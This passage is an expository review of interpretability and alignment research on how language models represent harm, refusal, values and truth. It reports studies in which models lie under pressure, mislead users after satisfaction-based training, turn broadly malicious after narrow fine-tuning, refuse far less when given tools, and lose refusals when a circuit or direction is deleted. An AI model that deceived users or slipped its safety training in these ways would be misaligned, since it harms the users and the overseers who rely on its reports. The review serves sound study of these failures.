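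Harm still influenced refusals despite the near-zero similarity. When the researchers pushed along the harm direction at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. A random push of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. Pushing along the refusal direction had almost no effect, unlike in the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in every language but converts that detection into refusals unevenly. Weaker detection may also contribute, because the harm signal was smaller in every Indian language than in English, by about a third or more.

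Tools have a similar effect on refusals. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026), eight models received the same harmful requests either in conversation or with software tools and an instruction to use them. Refusal rates were between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points lower with tools. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused 94% of the requests in conversation but only 10% with tools. Refusals also fell when the models could see the tools but were told to reply in prose, so much of the effect came from the setting rather than from using the tools.

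A direction fitted on conversations still separated harmful from harmless tool requests, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91. The AUC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.81, which is hard to explain if the direction recorded only whether the model would refuse. The model refused 10% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, so such a direction would reach an AUC of only $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$.

At the same harm reading, the models were much less likely to refuse when they had tools. The gap was widest for requests with the lowest harm readings, where refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. Rodríguez and colleagues describe this as a higher threshold for turning recognised harm into refusal. They note that part of the gap could come from differences in wording or in scoring, since a language model judged the conversations while tool calls were checked directly.

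The harm directions from conversation and tool use also differed, with similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71. Vocabulary may account for part of the score, a risk that *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* notes for such directions. The tool study therefore shows that information about harm carries over between settings, but it is weaker evidence that a single concept of harm does.

### Why the similarity figures conflict

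Rodríguez and colleagues also compared harm directions with refusal directions and found them closely aligned, with a similarity of 0.76 to 0.97 of the highest value that noise in the estimates would allow. This looks incompatible with the figure of at most 0.10 in Sarvam-30B and the similarity of about 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2.

The studies differ in where they measured harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and the refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Kompella and Mahajan used positions even further apart, reading harm from the request and refusal from the verdict. Rodríguez and colleagues read both at the same position, just before the first output token.

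At a single position, subtracting averages can make two separate signals look alike. Suppose that the activation contains a harm signal along a direction $u$ and a refusal signal along a perpendicular direction $v$, both of strength 1. If the model's refusal rate is 90 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, the harm direction comes out as $u + 0.9v$. Now compare the harmful requests that the model refused with those it accepted. If the refused ones were also more harmful, by 0.5 on the same scale, the refusal direction comes out as $v + 0.5u$. The similarity between these two estimates is

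$$\frac{0.5 + 0.9}{\sqrt{1+0.9^2}\,\sqrt{1+0.5^2}} \approx 0.93$$

even though $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular. In this example, the similarity falls when the model refuses fewer harmful requests, because the harm estimate then contains less of $v$. The two models with the lowest alignment in the tool study, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, were also the two that refused least when using tools. Two models are too few to confirm the explanation, but they fit it.

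Reading the directions at different positions can instead make them look less similar than they are. A model may move information about harm from one position to another and store it along a new direction, which would lower the similarity even if both directions represented the same thing. Noise also lowers it, and Kompella and Mahajan did not report their figure as a share of the highest similarity the noise would allow. In 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models like Llama 2, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so 0.1 is a weak similarity but probably more than chance.

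Differences between the models may explain some of the conflict, especially since Sarvam-30B reasons at length before its verdict. A better comparison would measure both directions at both positions in the same model, using harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses equally often. Until someone does this, the interventions are better evidence than the similarities between the directions. Pushing along the harm direction caused refusals in both Zhao and colleagues' models and Sarvam-30B, and the inversion task separated the effects of the two directions without relying on the angle between them.

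### Refusals before alignment training

Arditi and colleagues studied chat models, and many researchers assumed that refusal came from fine-tuning. In 2024, interpretability researchers tested this assumption by giving 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%.

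Refusal directions from the chat models also worked in the base models. Adding one made the base models refuse more often, and deleting it removed most refusals in Qwen and Gemma. Joad and colleagues cite these results as a sign that fine-tuning amplifies something already present. This would support the concept-first account if the refusals depended on harm. The gap between 48% and 3% doesn't show that they did, because ordinary harmless instructions also lack alarming words, and those words could have triggered the refusals.

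Later base models also refuse, though at very different rates. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, tested three models on harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. These rates depend on the prompt's format, since a base model may continue a request in many ways that are neither a refusal nor an answer.

One objection is that these models may have learned their refusals from chatbots. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its responses spread across the web, and later base models could have been trained on many examples of an assistant declining a harmful request. In that case, a refusal from a base model would show that its pretraining data included some alignment data from other models. Some developers also deliberately begin alignment during pretraining. Qwen2's pretraining data included instructions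 and text written by earlier Qwen models, and Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data.

LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests even though its web data dates from before ChatGPT, so a model can refuse without having trained on chatbot text. Pythia-12B, trained on an older and openly documented dataset, refused 13%. People wrote sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that" long before chatbots did, often because they did not know the answer.

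But LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. Pushing LLaMA 1 along its own refusal direction often made it say it did not understand the request or could not help, and deleting that direction barely changed its refusal rate. In the chat version, deleting its own refusal direction prevented refusals, but deleting LLaMA 1's direction did not. Fine-tuning seems to have built a partly new refusal mechanism here, while in Gemma and Qwen it mainly strengthened an existing one.

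The objection therefore succeeds against the strong claim that human text alone gives base models the refusal mechanism of a modern assistant. It does not undermine the weaker claim that many current base models have much of that mechanism before post-training begins. LLaMA 1 was also less capable, which could explain some of the difference. Training two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data includes chatbot text would be a better test than comparing models from different years.

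### Does a refusal circuit recognise harm?

Yu, Huang and colleagues also looked for *circuits*, small sets of components that can produce a behaviour by themselves. For each model, they searched for a set of neurons that would produce refusals on its own, while the rest of the network produced harmful answers. The circuits they found contained less than 1% of the neurons searched. On questions from BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the search, each isolated circuit produced refusals every time and the rest of the network never did.

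They then deleted each circuit and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random neurons. The table shows the results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The Mistral model used here was instruction-tuned, so only the first two rows are for base models.

| Model | Refusals: intact | Refusals: circuit deleted | Refusals: random neurons deleted | Harmful responses: intact | Harmful responses: circuit deleted | Harmful responses: random neurons deleted |
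|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 0% | 38% | 48% | 91% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 0.6% | 23% | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36% | 0.6% | 42% | 42% | 88% | 35% |

The result is clearest for Llama, where random deletion left the rate of harmful responses almost unchanged. In Qwen, random deletion also removed more than half of the refusals and nearly doubled the harmful responses, so general damage may explain part of the effect of deleting the circuit. Each comparison used only one random set.

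There was also more than one such circuit. Yu, Huang and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits $A$ and $B$ as the number of neurons in both, divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Independent searches of the same model found circuits with an average overlap of 26%. Two circuits of 10,000 neurons with that overlap would share about 4,100. Random sets that size would overlap by about 0.4%, so the circuits had much in common. They also differed, which means the model had several ways to produce a refusal. The researchers suggest that some of the shared neurons may serve basic language skills.

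To track how refusal changes during alignment, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama base model and repeated the search at successive checkpoints, starting each time from the previous checkpoint's circuit. The overlap between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% at the beginning to 78% after 20 checkpoints. The base model's circuit overlapped by about 60% with those from several checkpoints later. This looks like gradual change in an existing mechanism, without a phase transition.

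However, the method favours continuity, because a search that starts from an old circuit tends to end near it. Independent searches find circuits that differ far more, even when the model has not changed. Some of the drift could also come from the search itself. Repeating the search on one unchanged checkpoint, starting each time from the last result, would show how much.

None of this shows that the circuits recognise harm. The search used only harmful requests and rewarded the circuit for writing refusals, so it did not select for neurons that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A set of neurons that answered every question with an apology would also have refused 100% of the BeaverTails questions. The isolated circuits refused far more often than the complete base models, possibly because they had lost whatever normally determines when the model refuses. Testing an isolated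 circuit on matched harmful and harmless requests, such as blowing up a house and blowing up a balloon, would be more informative.

Yu, Huang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from an experiment in which they aligned Llama-3-8B by training only the neurons in its circuit. After SFT on refusals, harmful responses fell from 50% to 6% on HarmBench, but only from 64.5% to 62% on harmful XSTest questions that are worded like harmless ones. The model had learned to refuse requests that looked harmful, as the form-first account predicts. With preference optimisation on a different dataset, harmful responses to these XSTest questions fell to 48.5%, and the model refused only 3.2% of the harmless XSTest questions. The training method and data therefore affected how closely refusals matched actual harm, even when training could change only the circuit.

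## Values and misbehaviour tracked through fine-tuning

Refusal circuits seem to drift gradually during fine-tuning. To measure changes a user would notice, researchers can put the same questions to successive checkpoints and score the responses. The scores show when behaviour changes, and whether it changes first in situations like the training examples or everywhere at once. Researchers have done this for opinions that a model picks up from ordinary post-training and for broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrow bad examples.

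### Opinions that settle early

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, separately on two SFT datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers. They asked every checkpoint 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

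Let $v_t(T)_s$ be the average probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at checkpoint $t$. *Drift magnitude* is the change in this probability between the start $t$ and the end $t'$ of a training phase:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

*Drift time* is the fraction of the phase's steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

During supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Llama-3-3B on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points (a drift magnitude of 0.38) and was already close to its peak after 9% of the steps (a drift time of 0.09). The run lasted about 6,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500, so 9% is roughly the first checkpoint after the start, and the rise could have taken all 500 steps or only 50.

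The same base model trained on Alpaca became more supportive of immigration (0.15) and hardly more neutral (0.01). The shifts match the stances in each dataset, as the data-dependent account predicts. Among examples related to the test topics, 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

It is less clear that the model acquired values. Bhatia and colleagues treat values as positions behind a model's responses, but they can only read stances from the text, and their "neutral" category includes answers that avoid taking a position. Of the 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. If that sample is typical, about 45% of all the relevant WildChat examples were refusals. A model could match these by learning a stock sentence about having no personal opinions, without changing how it weighs arguments about immigration.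 Models also tend to learn frequent patterns like this one first.

Refusals cannot explain the drift towards support on Alpaca, though a generally agreeable tone might. Researchers could improve the experiment by scoring refusals separately at each checkpoint and by giving the model tasks in which a value has consequences, such as recommending one of two immigration proposals.

### Why preference optimisation changed little

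Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two popular preference datasets, using three algorithms: direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant called SimPO, and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The models' stances mostly stayed close to what they were after SFT. In the three topics reported in detail, most changes were below 0.2, and the largest was a rise of 0.27 in support for climate action.

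The datasets seem to be the main reason. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or writing style. The DPO loss shows why such pairs have little effect on stance:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the SFT model it started from, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. Suppose both responses support immigration and the preferred one is better organised. Making support more likely raises both terms by similar amounts, which barely changes the loss. Making good organisation more likely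 raises only the first term, so training on such pairs mostly teaches form.

To test this explanation, the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained models to prefer the supporting response in one condition and the opposing response in the other. The table shows the immigration results for Llama-3-3B when this training started from its WildChat version.

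| Algorithm | Rise in support when training preferred support | Rise in opposition when training preferred opposition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Preference optimisation can therefore change stances a great deal when the pairs differ in stance. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the gap between algorithms to their objectives. PPO, for example, penalises departures from the SFT model. But they ran DPO at twenty times the learning rate of the other two algorithms, which could explain much of the gap. PPO sometimes changed stances too, raising opposition to climate action by 0.42 in another of their models.

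SFT also seems to be the training stage that matters most in much larger models. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2026) applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These models scored much like the production versions on a range of safety tests. The researchers compared finished models, so the result does not show how early in SFT the safe behaviour appeared.

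### Narrow bad examples with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow dataset with a very specific form changes answers that share none of that form. This is nearly the opposite of the WildChat result, in which a broad dataset may have taught a model little more than a habit of wording.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws for users who had not asked for insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile preferences on questions unrelated to programming. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains, models trained on secure code did not do this, nor did models trained on insecure code written for a harmless educational purpose. The educational control is more informative because its output was similar in form and differed only in apparent intent, so the spread of misbehaviour to other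 questions must have depended on more than the form of the code.

Training on insecure code does not make every model broadly misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained versions of 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another language model scored the completions. When an opening asked for a reaction to a betrayal, DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about hunting the person down with a gun. Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, scored significantly worse after insecure code in both training runs. Other kinds of data, such as bad medical advice, produce broad misalignment more reliably. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*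 (2026) cites an argument that such narrow datasets are an unrealistic stand-in for full training, where developers mix many kinds of example.

### Does the narrow behaviour come first?

If a model first learned the narrow task and only later something general, an early checkpoint should write insecure code but behave normally elsewhere. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for such checkpoints in runs of about 40 steps. In each run that ended in misalignment, they found the last checkpoint whose completions were not significantly worse than those of the model trained on secure code. By that checkpoint, the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the checkpoint was at step 8.

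Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned on the same test, at around 39% of task progress. Many of the test items concern harm and safety, which are closer to bad medical advice than to insecure code, so some of what looks like misalignment spreading beyond the training task may just be the trained behaviour.

The order also varied between runs of the same model, so a single run could have supported either conclusion. Besides the sentence openings, Schreiber and Goldstein used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In one run of DeepSeek's base model on insecure code, truthfulness did not fall until the model had learned the whole task. In the other run, it fell when the model had learned only 6%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

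Arnold and Lörch (2025) analysed the broad change as a phase transition and divided it into parts. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, they found that style and persona shifted first and alignment last. Alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. This fits the form-first account, except that the model learned the form of misaligned responses.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data containing different amounts of bad material, and measured hallucination and malicious behaviour at every checkpoint. In the medical runs, hallucination was another early sign, rising about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour did. In the mathematics runs, hallucination rose but malicious behaviour never did.

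One explanation is that bad medical answers contain confident falsehoods, which a model can copy directly, but at most imply malice. Wrong answers in mathematics imply little about intent, so training on them should be less likely to make a model malicious. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs, however, alignment scores fell first, at around 39% of progress, while truthfulness fell at around 88% in the models that lost it. The results may be compatible, because inventing facts and repeating misconceptions are different failures and the models differ too. But they do not establish that false statements generally come before harmful intentions.

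### A shared line for narrow and broad behaviour

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared narrow and broad behaviour across many finished models. They fine-tuned five models from several families on unsafe answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers there and in other domains, such as DIY. They varied the learning rate, training length, amount of data and other settings. For each pair of domains, the results lay close to one line after a *probit* transformation, which converts a rate into the matching position on a normal distribution:

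$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate in another domain, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Roughly the same line fit all five models. The fit explained at least 90% of the variation in every pair of domains in the main comparison, which also covered sycophancy.

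A line like this rules out a stage in which the narrow behaviour becomes common while the broad behaviour stays unchanged, but it still allows a long lag. The table uses an invented line with $\alpha = -2$ and a slope of $\beta = 0.8$, which is close to some of the slopes that Mukherjee and colleagues measured.

| Unsafe answers in the training domain | Unsafe answers in another domain |
|---|---|
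| 16% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 84% | 12% |
| 98% | 34% |

When the model gives unsafe answers to half the questions in the training domain, it does so for only 2% in the other domain, which a small test could easily miss. As the rate in the training domain rises from 84% to 98%, the rate in the other domain nearly triples. The relationship between the two rates never changes, but someone who saw only these percentages might conclude that the model mastered the task and then began to generalise. Schreiber and Goldstein's 93% could partly reflect this effect.

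Each point on the line is a separate finished model, so we can only assume that a single model moves along the line as it trains. One exception to the line is OLMo-3-7B, which had a slope of 0.16 for one pair of domains, against 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. Mukherjee and colleagues trained on bad advice, where Schreiber and Goldstein also found little separation between task and spread. Training on insecure code may give different results.

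Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would fit the data equally well with less damage to the model's wider behaviour. None did so convincingly. Mukherjee and colleagues had more success by changing which layers they trained. When they trained only the last three layers on bad medical advice, the slope for DIY questions was 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the first three. The last three layers could still learn the narrow behaviour well, but less of it spread. Sycophancy transferred almost completely in both cases.

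### A general concept or a resemblance between prompts

The broad effect looks like evidence for the concept-first account, in which training on insecure code connects the model's responses to a general representation of bad conduct that it already had. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but only with an extra penalty on changes to its output. The general solution fits the training data better, withstands disturbance better, and has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. If the concept-first account is right, the general change is easier to learn because the model already learned most of what it needs during pretraining.

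Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) dispute that a single general representation is responsible for emergent misalignment. They found that fine-tuned models gave more "evil" answers to test prompts that lay closer to the average training example in the base model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and "evil" averaged −0.73. The effect also varied considerably with the format of the training data, and no misalignment direction they found transferred between differently trained models. These results look more like a cue spreading to similar inputs, as with the refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues studied. But closeness in activation space may itself reflect shared meaning, so the correlation does not fully distinguish between the two explanations.

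Some of the misalignment may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from learning bad behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on real chemistry questions with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the upvoted ones caused some. Because fine-tuning of any kind can wear away earlier safety training, Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted the effect of training on secure code.

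Further training can correct a misaligned model's behaviour, but the correction can be narrower than it seems. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct examples suppresses the misalignment, even when they come from a different domain. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Only 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but misaligned answers returned at a low rate when prompts resembled the original coding data. The later training had restored good behaviour in familiar situations, but a surface cue could still trigger the old behaviour.

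### Internal change with flat behaviour scores

Behaviour scores can also stay flat while a model changes internally. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models and one instruction-tuned model on helpful responses, harmless responses or a mixture. At each checkpoint they ran 750 prompts and treated the activations at the final token as a cloud of points. Their method joins points within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and close. Comparing these records shows how much the shape of the cloud has changed.

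Most of the change came early, and in Gemma-3-1B it peaked around step 20 of 300. Yet the three base models refused only about 2% to 3% of harmful prompts throughout, a rate Malhotra and colleagues regard as noise. In the instruction-tuned model, Phi-3-mini, refusals rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training data.

The base models' early burst of change was almost the same for helpful, harmless and mixed training, and the three separated mainly towards the end. The burst is therefore more likely to reflect something the three share, such as the format of a conversation, than learning about harm. The models' next-token probabilities also changed, at about the same time as the internal shape or slightly later, so behaviour was flat only when judged by refusals, a coarse measure.

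Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions a model's activations effectively use. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation that lies along the $i$-th main direction, the *effective rank* is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Effective rank measures how many directions a model's activations vary along, so variation spread equally over four directions gives a rank of 4. In a family of post-trained Llama models, SFT and DPO increased the effective rank. They also improved performance on data like the training examples but made it less robust on other data. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduced both the rank and the variety of the models' responses. The SFT and DPO result would be consistent with a model learning particular examples instead of a general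 rule. However, effective rank describes all the activations together and does not measure changes in individual concepts.

### How gradual change can look abrupt

Claims about phase transitions depend on how often researchers save checkpoints and what they plot on the horizontal axis. Malhotra and colleagues first saved checkpoints every 50 steps, which would have put Gemma's peak at step 20 between two checkpoints. Saving one every 5 steps revealed a rise, a peak and a decline. In most of Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' runs, misalignment rose fairly steadily as training loss fell. In some runs the loss dropped within a few steps and then levelled off, so misalignment plotted against steps would appear to jump.

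Detection thresholds can also make a gradual change look sudden. If 1% of a model's answers are misaligned, a test of 100 answers has a 37% chance of finding none. At 5%, the chance is only 0.6%, so a slow rise from 1% to 5% can look like a change from absent to present. Schreiber and Goldstein date the onset of misalignment by statistical significance, with 720 completions per model, so a larger test might have dated it earlier and lowered the 93% figure. Small samples can also create apparent differences between runs. When Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared learning-rate schedules, the largest apparent advantage of one run over another shrank steadily as they scored more answers.

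Scoring also distorts the results when it turns a probability into a yes or no. Suppose a model always writes the more likely of two possible first tokens, one of which begins a refusal. If the probability of that token rises from 45% to 55%, the model's refusal rate on that prompt goes from 0% to 100%. Measuring the probability would show a small, steady change.

A real phase transition should still appear with closer checkpoints, larger samples and a continuous score, and should recur in several training runs. The early reorganisation that Malhotra and colleagues found meets much of this standard, since it kept its shape at 5-step intervals and recurred in repeated runs of three models. Bhatia and colleagues' result on immigration would need checkpoints every few steps to show whether neutrality appeared all at once, and separate scoring of refusals to show whether it was more than a refusal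 to answer.

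## What models represent as true and what they say

A refusal can pass for a neutral opinion, and in much the same way a correct answer can pass for an honest one. Suppose a model says that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is true. That answer alone reveals little about honesty, because tests of honesty often merge four things:

- **Accuracy:** what the model represents as true matches the world.
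- **Representation of truth:** its activations separate the statements it treats as true from those it treats as false.
- **Willingness:** it states what it represents, even under pressure to say something else.
- **Manner:** it uses the wording of honesty, such as hedges, apologies and "I don't know".

A model can be honest and still wrong if its figures are outdated. Adding "I could be mistaken" to every answer gives a model the manner of honesty, regardless of what it represents as true. In the terms used for refusal, this manner is the form and the representation of truth is the concept. Willingness to be honest depends on the connection between the concept and what the model says.

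### Statements that contradict beliefs

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, scored accuracy and honesty separately on about 1,500 cases. Each case puts a model under pressure to misstate a fact, for instance by giving it the job of protecting someone's public image. The researchers also asked about the same fact three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions. If the answers given without pressure agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief. They scored a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief, and the belief as inaccurate if it contradicted the facts. They counted evasive answers as neither honest nor dishonest.

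No leading model in the reported results openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of cases, GPT-4o in 45% and Grok 2 in 63%. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because only a model with a consistent belief can contradict it, and larger models gave consistent answers more often.

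In this test, the model's "belief" is also a statement, made under easier conditions, rather than a reading of its activations. Role-play complicates the test further because, as Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a model playing a press officer may represent that it is playing a part, or may hold different beliefs while it does so. When they had GPT-5 recheck their collection of apparent lies, about a quarter of the labels changed.

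*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines how training changes the link between a model's beliefs and its statements. In a simulated shop, a user asks for a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product, and compared Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

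| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before | Claimed the product had it, after |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 88% | 98% |
| Unspecified | 21% | 85% |
| Absent | 12% | 68% |

To check whether the model had become confused about the products, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability $p$ of its answer as its belief. With $y = 1$ for a claim that the feature is present and $y = 0$ for a claim that it is absent, their *Bullshit Index* is

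$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 1 means that claims hardly depend on beliefs. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would score 0, as an honest one would, so the sign of $r$ is needed to tell them apart. The index rose by 0.285 after training, and positive claims increased most where the model's belief in them was low. The training seems to have weakened the link between belief and statement more than it damaged the beliefs. These are small models trained for satisfaction alone, so the result shows what such a reward can do, not what ordinary post-training does.

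Comparing statements with beliefs also misses *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each misleading tactic reduced the benefit users got from their purchases. For paltering, the estimated loss rose from 0.49 to 0.89 after training, more than for any other tactic they measured.

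A model's willingness to state what it knows can also depend on the topic. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models on subjects that Chinese developers censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The models often asserted falsehoods but sometimes gave the correct facts. When asked to judge their own responses, they identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did, so they evidently had much of the knowledge. Fine-tuning them on honest answers about unrelated subjects made them more truthful on the censored ones, though none of the methods tested removed every falsehood.

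Researchers often study lying in models they have trained to lie, which makes it harder to establish what the models believe. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to represent it as green. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many such models do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. They built 13 new ones and used the models' written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs.

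### Truth directions after post-training

If post-training mainly affects willingness, the representation of truth should survive it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by finding truth and refusal directions in the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and using them in its post-trained version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table compares the base model's directions with the post-trained model's own.

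| Test on the post-trained model | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: probe accuracy on statements about cities | 95% | 96% |
| Truth: effect of steering on true-or-false answers about cities (1 is the maximum) | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Refusal: harmful requests still refused after deletion (98% before) | 1% | 95% |
| Refusal: harmless requests refused after addition (0% before) | 100% | 8% |

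The truth direction carried over almost perfectly, but the refusal direction hardly transferred at all. The truth result also held in Mistral, and the refusal result also held in Qwen and Gemma. A version of Llama whose only post-training was SFT was an intermediate case, since adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

However, the comparison favours truth. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, while the post-trained model refused 98%, so their "refusal directions" may contain different mixtures of harm and refusal.

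The truth direction may also be a mixture, partly encoding the word the model is about to write. Du and colleagues showed the model four labelled examples, asked it to label a new statement "TRUE" or "FALSE", and read the direction just before it answered. A task in which "TRUE" was the right label for a false statement could separate the statement's truth from the model's next word, much as Zhao and colleagues' inversion task separated harm from refusal.

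A direction that separates true from false statements about cities may also fail in other settings. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on *sycophantic lying*, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They asked models science and mathematics questions plainly, then again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. In the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected sycophantic answers with an AUC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUC fell to 0.59 for 8B and 0.62 for 70B.

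Probes trained directly on sycophantic answers were almost perfect, so the chat models still represented the difference in some way. Post-training had moved it away from the direction for ordinary truth. But some of these answers may not be lies. A model told that the user has a doctorate in mathematics may revise its estimate, and its answer would then match its new belief. For this reason, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that might change a model's belief.

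Ying and colleagues also found a direction that separated true from false in every domain they tested. Steering along it made the models' answers slightly worse, while steering along domain-specific directions improved them. The most general representation of truth can therefore be read from the models, but it may not be the one they use to answer.

### Hedging where the model is likely to be wrong

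Counting hedges is easy but reveals little about a model's honesty. For example, two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions, get 40 wrong and hedge 20 answers. One hedges on every medical question, though it is wrong about medicine no more often than about other subjects. The other hedges when its internal confidence is low. The table compares them with the real models tested in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026). The AUC measures how well hedging separates wrong answers from right ones.

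| Model | Hedged answers that were wrong | Unhedged answers that were wrong | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: hedges on medical questions | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Invented: hedges at low confidence | 18 of 20 (90%) | 22 of 80 (28%) | 0.71 |
| Real models | 64% | 40% | 0.56 |

Both invented models have the same manner, but only the second one's hedges help a reader decide which answers to check. The real models are closer to the first, since they gave three-quarters of their wrong answers without a hedge. Some questions didn't specify what they referred to, so the models had to guess, but they hedged only 27% of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22% of their other wrong answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

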